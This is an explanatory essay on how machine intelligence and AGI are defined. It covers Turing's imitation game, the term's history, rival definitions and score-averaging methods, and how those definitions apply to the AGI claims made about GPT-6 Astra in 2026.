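# Defining machine intelligence: do category boundaries matter once capabilities are measured?

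## What is asked when someone asks whether a machine is intelligent?

Machine intelligence is the ability of artificial systems to reason, learn, solve problems and do other things that people take as signs of intelligence in one another. Researchers have argued about how to define it since at least 1950. Two later terms are "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which broadly means AI with human-level ability across many kinds of cognitive task, and "superintelligence", which means AI well beyond that level. Researchers don't agree on a definition for any of these terms, although several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build AGI.

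In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that AGI had already arrived. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the host, Lex Fridman, had proposed an unusual standard for AGI, which was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it could, and added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Later in the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Few researchers accept Fridman's standard, but a researcher could reject it and still agree with Huang about everything AI agents could and could not do at the time.

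Someone who asks "is this machine intelligent?" may want to know what the machine can do. They may already know that and wonder whether "intelligent" is the right word for the machine. Or they may want to know what people ought to do if the word fits, such as trust the machine with a job or restrict its sale. People use the same sentence to ask all three questions, and they move from one to another without noticing.

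### An everyday case: adulthood

The law on adulthood shows the same parts more clearly. Suppose a girl of seventeen years and eleven months can hold down a job, follow the terms of a lease and drive a car. Each of these is a capability, something she can do under stated conditions. The conditions must be stated because she may drive well on a dry road and badly in snow. Once an examiner has watched her drive and recorded the result, her driving is also a measured property, meaning a feature for which there is a test result. Her age is a measured property too, but not a capability.

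"Adult" is a category label, a word that sorts people into members and non-members. The boundary is the rule that separates the two groups, and most countries set it at the eighteenth birthday. If the rule also specifies how to check whether someone is a member, such as by calculating their age from their birth certificate, it is an operational definition. Another person may use a different operational definition, under which nobody is an adult until they pay their own rent.

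Now suppose that her parents disagree about whether she is an adult. If one thinks she can manage money and the other doubts it, they disagree about a capability, and a few months of bank statements would help. If they agree about the money, but one means legal status and the other means maturity, they can end the disagreement by using two words. If they agree about all of that and still differ over whether she should leave home, neither defining "adult" nor testing her abilities will help. The label still matters, because on her birthday she gains the legal right to sign the lease, even though her abilities are the same as the day before.

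For machines, a system's success rate on a set of programming problems is a measured property, "AGI" is a category label, and one possible boundary is the median score of human adults on a range of tests. Conditions also matter. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn that the intelligence people attribute to a model depends on the software around it, as if they judged a person more intelligent for having a calculator. They also distinguish what a system can do from how it does it and from what it tends to do. For example, a system that can write a convincing lie may rarely do so, and testing whether it can does not measure how often it does.

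### Turing's substitution

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define its terms. He said that if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of "think", an opinion poll could answer the question. He considered this absurd and replaced the question with a game.

In Turing's game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Because the messages are typed, the machine isn't at a disadvantage for not looking or sounding human. Turing expected that in about fifty years machines would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of answering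 correctly after five minutes.

Turing called the original question, "Can machines think?", "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Yet he predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. That prediction concerns a label, while his prediction about how well machines would fool an interrogator concerns a capability, so either could have come true without the other.

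Turing's imitation game is only half of an operational definition of thinking, because playing well counts as evidence that a machine thinks but playing badly doesn't settle the question. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still play badly, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. He replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well.

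Turing also conceded that he could not entirely drop the original question of whether machines can think, because people would disagree about whether his test was a fair substitute, as they later did. Kahn recalls two chatbots, Eliza and Eugene Goostman. Eliza, from the mid-1960s, followed mostly fixed rules but still persuaded some users that it understood them. Eugene Goostman officially passed a live Turing test competition in 2014 while lacking most human cognitive skills. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) accept that modern language models pass some versions of the test, but they conclude that the test is insufficient as a yardstick for AGI rather than that the models think.

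Morris and colleagues keep one part of Turing's approach. They argue that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, and that what it can do is both easier to measure and more important for judging its effects. It is hard to dispute that capabilities are easier to measure, but whether they are more important depends on which effects a person has in mind. Someone who wonders whether a machine can suffer will learn little from a list of the tasks it completes.

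### Where the term "AGI" came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from a paper about arms races. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, used the phrase for systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" which would otherwise need a human intelligence. Such systems did not have to be conscious. What mattered to Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, was that they could take the place of human brains in running a mine or planning a battle. People get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent to senseless wars, and he thought that people, more than materials or technology, had limited the pace of weapons development in the Cold War. He drew the boundary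 where he expected the danger to be. (Both Kahn and Burnell and colleagues quote his definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more like a remark about minds than it was.)

Hardly anyone noticed the paper. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, independently came up with the same term, "artificial general intelligence". Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on ways to build AI of broad ability, and needed a title. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel explained that he knew his working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, because narrow AI is real AI too. "Strong AI" implied that existing systems were weak, which didn't fit the chess computer Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already used the term for a thesis about whether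 computers have minds. So Goertzel emailed friends for ideas and chose Legg's, without much enthusiasm. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date Legg's coinage to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers "2002 or so".

The book's definition required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", along with the ability to solve varied complex problems and to learn to solve new ones that the system did not know about when it was built. A system with no understanding of itself that could run every factory and staff office in a country would meet Gubrud's definition but not the book's.

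Nobody has ever had the authority to choose between the two. The Interconnects newsletter essay *AGI is what you want it to be* points out that no regulator or academic community controls the term, so people bring their own goals and values to it. Legg later offered a looser definition. Kahn quotes him in 2025 defining AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, and asks which things and which people this covers.

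### Seventy definitions of intelligence

Intelligence has no agreed definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Herbert Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined it as the ability to solve hard problems.

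Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter thought that many definitions of intelligence make the same point in different words. The recurring features they found were that an agent deals with an environment, succeeds at some goal, and can adapt to different goals and surroundings. They combined these into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They wrote that it is difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively correct, though some are more concise, precise and general than others.

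Legg and Hutter leave learning and understanding out of the summary sentence because they take them to be implicit, since an agent without them would not succeed in many environments. This defence works less well for efficiency. Two of the AI researchers in their own collection, Ray Kurzweil and Pei Wang, made limited resources part of what intelligence is, but the summary sentence does not distinguish an agent that reaches its goals with few resources from one that needs enormous effort. The omission matters when judging current models. In Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the AI researcher Joscha Bach denies that they are truly intelligent because they need to read the whole internet and use vast computing power to do what they do.

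In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned a verbal definition of intelligence into a mathematical measure that applies to any agent. The measure uses rewards instead of instructions, as experiments on animals do. An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people, but Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale for machines, which may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude and keep improving. Such a scale has no point where intelligence begins, just as a thermometer has no mark for "hot", so anyone who wants a boundary has to add one.

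How precise a term needs to be depends on its use. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) argues for starting with a working definition, because people sensibly discussed self-driving cars before they had an exact definition of one, but a word that carries no information is useless. The essay starts from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and builds towards an operational definition of AGI.

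### Level and breadth

Machine intelligence varies along at least two dimensions. Level is how well a system does a given task, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does at that level. Much confusion comes from treating intelligence, generality, AGI and superintelligence as successive points on a single scale. Musser illustrates the two dimensions with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but could barely form a sentence. Goertzel adds that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some problems than at others. Generality is therefore also a matter of degree.

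AGI and superintelligence are labels for regions of this space, and Morris and colleagues define their boundaries explicitly. Their "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and they think this level best fits most earlier ideas of AGI. They define superintelligence as outperforming every human across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Kahn describes it as AI smarter than all humans combined, which is a much stricter standard, because a machine could outperform each chemist in the world and still achieve less than all chemists do together.

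People often blur these distinctions in conversation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", which is fair for a scale like Legg and Hutter's, where nothing distinguishes that level from others. But machines reaching it may still have large effects on the world, as Gubrud, for one, expected.

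### The question

Psychologists have long had a version of this dispute. Legg and Hutter report in *Universal Intelligence* that most psychologists accept that standard intelligence tests are reliable and predict such things as academic performance. Some still deny that the tests measure intelligence, or think they measure only part of it. If these doubters expect the scores to fail to predict some ability, their claim is testable. Otherwise, it is harder to see what they are denying, unless it is the esteem that goes with the word "intelligence". Legg and Hutter suspect that this esteem largely explains why the debate is so heated, because a definition of intelligence concerns how people measure and value one another.

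The same difficulty arises for machines. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it suggested that AGI might have arrived. Two engineers could have identical and complete test records for the model, yet one might call it AGI and the other refuse. Do they disagree about anything that matters? They might expect different results on tasks that nobody has tried. They might disagree about whether there is a fact about the model's mind that no test can detect, or about what OpenAI is now allowed to do with it. Or it might turn out, when they are questioned, that they disagree only about what "AGI" means.

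## How can the same results count as AGI under one definition and not another?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age also quotes him predicting that people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI was created (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Four days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

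*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold. Both had been more specific in the spring. In March, Huang declared that AGI had been achieved, by the standard that an AI could create a billion-dollar company, even if the company didn't last. Unless he had since changed his standard, AGI could not have newly arrived in September. Brockman had put OpenAI "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. In remarks that R&D World quotes in *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he expected AGI to handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer but still be "jagged", meaning far above human level on some abilities and far below it on others.

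By that description, a model could be AGI and still fail at things a child can do. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh sees such failures as a reason to doubt that AGI has arrived, whereas Brockman had already allowed for them. The two men might agree on what Astra fails at and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

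Others declined to apply the label. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation whose test produced the most widely quoted result, wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought no definition was stable enough to judge Astra against. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

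### The evidence both sides had

ARC Prize's test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there. Finishing a game in fewer actions, relative to a human baseline, earns a higher score.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on this test with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model that manages its prompts, tools and memory during a test. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations instead of letting them overflow. The Provider Adapter run cost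 $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the Standard run. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game almost from scratch at each move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in attributing a low score to the harness, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support this explanation.

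TNW, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness that let Claude Opus 5, a model by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, go from 30.2% to clearing every level. Anyone who thinks that 99.9% in a tailored harness makes Astra AGI should probably say the same of Claude Opus 5, but Nvidia's Huang named only Astra.

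Results on other tests were more mixed. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics problems. Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, lists 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out whole business workflows. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports a rise from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.6% for Astra, while the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to about 40. Live Science, in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, reports that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same score as Astra's predecessor, and found that Astra did worse than its predecessor on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

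OpenAI also revised some of its published figures after the launch. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found five altered numbers, including a hallucination rate (how often the model states falsehoods as fact) that went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A draft for the press had put Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at 98.6%. ARC Prize lists that score for the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, and lists 99.9% for the setting two levels lower. OpenAI may simply have swapped one real result for a better one, although choosing the best of six settings also makes a model look better than it is. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call the general practice "benchmaxxing".

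All of this was public by the time the argument about AGI began, and Walsh, ARC Prize and OpenAI could all read the same table.

### Four definitions applied to Astra

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts definitions of AGI by their unit of achievement, or what a system gets credit for. Two definitions can both require "human-level" ability while one counts completed tasks and the other measures how fast a system learns, so sorting them by wording would be misleading.

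**OpenAI's charter** defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This sets two requirements: the system must be able to do most kinds of paid work, and it must do them without a person directing each step. Astra has made the most progress on the second. Business Standard notes that it can fill out forms, update records and install software largely on its own once it has a goal. There is little evidence on the first. A score of 41.4% on AutomationBench doesn't show whether a human worker would have done better or worse, and a few office benchmarks cover only a small sample of what people do for a living. "Most" is also ambiguous, because the majority of occupations might account for a minority of wages. Johnson objects to using economic value as the measure because it depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to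 reward. A change in wages could therefore move the boundary with no change in any machine. A supporter can rightly reply that people care about AGI largely because of what it will do to work, but that makes the charter's definition better suited to predicting disruption than to describing a mind.

**DeepMind's Levels of AGI** classifies systems by the depth and breadth of their abilities. Morris and colleagues put the language models of 2023 at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". The next level, "Competent AGI", requires a system to perform as well as a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Placing Astra on this scale would require an agreed set of cognitive tasks, which Morris and colleagues did not supply. Burnell and colleagues, who took up that work, divide cognition into ten faculties. They propose to test a system on each faculty with tasks it has never seen, give the same tasks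 to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and report the percentage of people the system beats. But they only show profiles of hypothetical systems. They say that existing benchmarks leave large gaps in four faculties: attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition. Nobody can therefore complete the exercise for Astra yet.

***A Definition of AGI*** (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of correlations between test scores. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in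 mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, which the tests measure with questions such as what the user and the model discussed yesterday.

A score for Astra on these ten domains would be the most useful missing number in the dispute. Nobody appears to have published one, which is odd because Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the tasks so that anyone can grade a model by hand. In August 2026 the project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Guessing Astra's score from its ARC-AGI-3 result would be risky, because Astra gained 37 points there from software that helps it remember earlier moves in a game. Hendrycks and colleagues treat something similar, using a very long working record to make up for missing long-term storage, as a "capability contortion" that hides a weakness. The 37-point gain doesn't show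 whether Astra would still remember the game a week later, which they would want to know.

**François Chollet**, who devised the first ARC test, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is the only one of the four definitions for which Astra has a directly relevant result. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

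ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI because its definition includes the word "any", and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while most of what people learn to do has neither. The word "efficiently" is also open to interpretation. Astra needed few actions, but its best run cost as much as ARC Prize would have paid people for more than 1,400 attempts at a game, before bonuses. Counting actions within a game also leaves out whatever Astra learned in training.

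| Definition | Unit of achievement | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Scores on office and computer tasks; none covering most paid work | Undecided |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Depth and breadth of cognitive performance | No complete set of tasks exists | No evidence for "Competent AGI" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | No published score; GPT-5 scored 57% | No evidence |
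| Chollet and ARC Prize | Efficiency of learning new skills | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Strong result on one test; ARC Prize does not call it AGI |

Astra does not clearly qualify as AGI under any of the four definitions. It very likely does under a looser one, such as "outperforms most people at many cognitive tasks". Many people use the term in roughly that sense in conversation, and it may be what Huang had in mind.

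The AGI Society's comparison, published a week after the launch, covers a wider range of tests. It starts with Turing's imitation game, for which the Society had to use results from earlier GPT models, and includes a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The Society concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". It also points out that it would be a mistake to cite OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, as evidence that Astra is AGI. OpenAI announced the solution within days of the launch, but a different and more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

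### Turning ten scores into one

Even if someone tested Astra on all ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* and everyone accepted the scores, people would still have to decide how to combine them.

The same scores can put a system close to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on how they are averaged. If a system scored 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth, its arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, would be 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, would be 0%, because multiplying by zero gives zero. Further testing would not help to choose between the two results.

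Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows that these are two points on a continuous range. For scores s₁ to s₁₀, the generalised mean is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The number p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula is the arithmetic mean, and a ten-point gain counts the same anywhere. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further, and as p approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest single score. Fares Fourati proposes averaging M(p) over the range from −1 to 1. He used an earlier version of GPT-5's scores, with a total of 58%. That total is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is 16%, the harmonic mean is 0%, and Fourati's averaged measure is 24%.

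GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero, not 16%. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny floor, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. His figure fits a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, which is still low, GPT-5's published scores would have a geometric mean of about 39%. The imaginary system with nine perfect scores would get 25% with Fourati's floor and 0% without it. This seemingly technical choice can therefore change the result by more than most new models do.

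The choice of mean also changes how fast progress seems. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% on memory storage. On the published scores, the arithmetic mean rises from 57% to 60%, which would suggest little progress. The geometric mean rises from about 15%, using Fourati's floor for zero scores, to about 54%.

Fourati prefers stricter averages because human abilities depend on one another and the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. That is a fair argument about engineering. He also notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in ARC Prize's series. This is weak evidence, since the two percentages measure different things and could easily be close by chance.

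Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this problem, warning that a system with a total of 90% but a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They accept that other weightings would be reasonable, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. They also set the threshold for AGI at 100%, where the choice of mean makes no difference because each of these means reaches 100% only when all ten scores do. The choice does matter for measuring how close a system is to AGI, or for applying a lower threshold.

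### Which humans, which tasks, how reliably, in which harness?

Definitions of AGI tend to be short, and whether a system qualifies depends largely on details they leave out. Johnson asked of another of OpenAI's definitions, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which humans it meant, smarter at what, under what conditions and with what tools.

Researchers compare machines with at least four different groups of people. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues use well-educated adults. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level, which excludes everyone who got stuck.

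Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness, which sceptics quote to play down its 99.9%, may already be better than the average human score. OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI made its estimate in a discussion of the public games, while ARC Prize scored Astra on a different set. OpenAI also benefits from a low human figure. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but that could be true even if most people would score below Astra.

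The choice of tasks matters because Astra's results range from 97.6% on hard mathematics to 41.4% on business workflows. Someone who chooses the tasks after seeing the results can argue either that Astra is AGI or that it isn't. Aguilera Briones therefore marks a definition down if it lets the claimant choose or change the tasks when making the claim.

Reliability is easy to overlook. A system that scores 73% might succeed every time on 73% of the tasks, or it might succeed 73% of the time on every task. An employer could use the first system by giving it only the tasks it can do, but would have to check all of the second system's work. Burnell and colleagues warn that a model can give wildly different results when it repeats the same complex task. Neither OpenAI's charter nor ARC Prize's definition specifies a required success rate. Measured reliability also depends on who is measuring it.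 OpenAI's internal test put Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2%, while a different test by Artificial Analysis put it at 51%.

The two obvious authorities disagree about which harness to use. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system with its built-in tools, because companies don't disclose enough for outsiders to separate the model from the rest and because nobody uses the bare model. OpenAI says that its products normally retain reasoning and summarise old messages, so on the second view the 99.9% is nearer to the right figure. People play the games with their memories intact, so removing a machine's memory seems a strange way to make the comparison fair. But Live Science reports complaints that the Provider Adapter is proprietary software which OpenAI's rivals cannot use. TNW replies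 that it relies on documented features which any developer can call. Both can be right, because those features work only with OpenAI's models. The 99.9% is good evidence of what an OpenAI customer could get Astra to do, but weaker evidence of how OpenAI's model compares with others.

### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones's June 2026 preprint is a rare attempt to check a single claim against rival definitions using a stated procedure, which he calls DAF-AGI, for Definitional Alignment Framework. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He assembled it from arguments people made between 2023 and 2025 and does not attribute it to any particular person.

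He first rated each kind of definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether it yields a usable test, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies the comparison group, and keeps a stable meaning over time. Separately, he recorded who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict and who may revise it. He refused to add up the ratings because he thought a total would hide the disagreements he wanted to show. Definitions based on outperforming people at tasks, the kind most favorable to claims that AGI has arrived, rated low on four of the five criteria.

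A definition based on task performance could support the claim of AGI, provided that people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. The claim was undecided under the economic definition for lack of evidence that machines were replacing workers. The rating on DeepMind's levels was "Emerging". The claim failed under both the ten-domain definition and Chollet's. A last group of thinkers, who hold that intelligence is too closely tied to values for any single definition, declined to answer.

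Aguilera Briones argues that the claim sounds demanding because it uses the phrase "well-educated adult", though it requires only wins on selected tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but require parity across all ten domains. The claim therefore sounds as if it meets the strict standard when it has been tested only against the lenient one. He doesn't say that this makes the claim false, only that nobody can settle it until the claimant picks a standard. He grants that a defender may reply that the strict standards are unreasonable, because a system that does most of an educated adult's job shouldn't also have to solve contrived puzzles. But that is an argument for choosing one definition over another, and the defender should make it openly.

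The preprint has serious limits, most of which its author concedes. He chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and no one else has repeated it to see whether their ratings would match. He tested whether the result held under a different grouping of the definitions, but he devised that grouping too. He also has a stake in the outcome, since he argues elsewhere in the paper that countries need to be able to contest imported definitions, and this is the subject of his wider research.

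His evidence is also dated. The verdict under Chollet's definition rested on results from 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 is a different test, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but nobody looking at Astra's results would now say that frontier systems can barely learn unfamiliar games. If someone repeated the exercise for Astra, that verdict would be the most likely to soften, and it would depend on ARC Prize's reasons for still withholding the label instead of on a low score. A verdict under the ten-domain definition would require someone to run the tests first.

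### Would most people pass?

A common complaint about the stricter definitions is that most people would fail them. The sample questions in *A Definition of AGI* cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in classical sculpture. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, and that a college degree would not be enough. They also describe humans as the only existing example of general intelligence. If most humans would fail the test, it seems to measure something other than general intelligence.

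The complaint also applies to milder standards. Burnell and colleagues describe one profile in which a system beats the human median on all ten of their faculties. Half of the sample falls below the median on any one faculty, so at most half can be above it on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. They are related, so the real share is larger than that. No human meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because nobody can outperform others at most kinds of work.

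Hendrycks and colleagues say they test capabilities that well-educated people frequently have, not the pooled knowledge of all such people, which would far exceed any individual's. Each capability is common, though few people have all of them. This answers the objection that the standard is superhuman, but not the objection that a person can have general intelligence without meeting it.

A better reply is that the definitions set a standard for machines, not for people. A company can copy a system and use it in a thousand different jobs, so it makes sense to ask whether the system can do what people in general can do. No one would ask that of a single employee, so on this reading a person who scores 70% has not failed. The reply works well for the charter, which is openly about replacing labour, but less well for a definition meant to capture general intelligence itself, because that standard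 should classify people correctly too.

Strict averages handle missing abilities worst. A totally blind person would presumably score zero in the visual domain of *A Definition of AGI*, and the geometric mean, without Fourati's floor, would then absurdly put their general intelligence at zero too. Fourati could argue that a person compensates for a missing sense in ways that a language model does not compensate for missing memory, and that may well be true, but the formula has no term for how particular abilities support one another.

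## If every property were known, would anything be left to ask?

Running the missing tests on Astra would settle part of the argument over whether it is AGI. If someone ran them all and everyone accepted the results, any remaining disagreement might seem to be only about a word. Philosophers argued for this view using clubs, nations and heaps of sand before anyone used the term "AGI", and their reasoning is easiest to follow with objects that nobody has strong feelings about.

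### Bleggs, rubes and clubs

In *Disguised Queries* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, imagines a factory where a worker sorts objects into two bins. Blue eggs are "bleggs" and red cubes are "rubes". Bleggs are also furry, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. One day a purple egg arrives. The worker isn't sure what to do with it, since bleggs are blue by definition, but the senior sorter calls it a blegg because it resembles bleggs in every other way.

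The worker later learns the reason for the sorting. About 98% of bleggs contain vanadium ore, and the other 2% contain palladium, as rubes do. Someone who asks "is this a blegg?" therefore usually wants to know which ore is inside. But almost all bleggs also glow faintly in the dark, including the few that contain palladium. A worker who finds one of those should throw it in the rube bin and still expect it to glow. Once the worker knows which ore an object contains and whether it glows, it is hard to see what they could still want to learn by asking whether it is really a blegg. Yudkowsky calls such a question a "disguised query" because it stands in for another question, and he thinks nobody would otherwise have a reason to care about it.

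The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point about clubs in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A textbook supplement from Broadview Press, *The Identity of Animals and People* (2011), retells his example. A club stops meeting, and several years later some of its members form a club with the same name and the same rules. A person can know every relevant fact and still be unsure whether it is the same club or a new one just like it. The members could choose an answer, but the choice would be arbitrary. Parfit called questions like this "empty".

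Parfit (1973) had already applied the idea to nations. It may be unclear whether a nation survived the Norman Conquest, but he argued that this is not a further fact for historians to discover. Once they know how far the conquest disrupted the people and the political system, "there is nothing left to know."

### The argument in steps

Applied to machines, the argument runs as follows.

1. A category label is a rule applied to a system's properties, so the properties fix whether the label applies.
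2. Someone has measured every property that bears on the decision at hand.
3. A person who knows those properties therefore learns nothing more about the system from the label.
4. An argument over the label is therefore only about words.

Information theory gives an exact version of step 3. Let X be the system's known properties, including all those that the rule uses, let L be the label, and let Y be any outcome that someone wants to predict. The quantity I(Y; L | X) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning L reduces uncertainty about Y for a person who already knows X. It equals

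I(Y; L | X) = H(L | X) − H(L | X, Y)

where H measures uncertainty. If X fixes L, a person who knows X has no uncertainty about L, so the first term is zero. Learning Y as well cannot increase that uncertainty, and uncertainty is never negative, so the second term is zero too. The label therefore adds no information about Y.

This holds for every Y, including a system's score on a test that nobody has written yet. X doesn't have to predict that score well. Two engineers who know the same properties may still disagree about the score, but neither can improve their prediction by working out whether the system counts as AGI. Premise 2 rules out factual disagreements that deciding on the label could help settle, so an argument about the label can't turn out to be an argument about facts.

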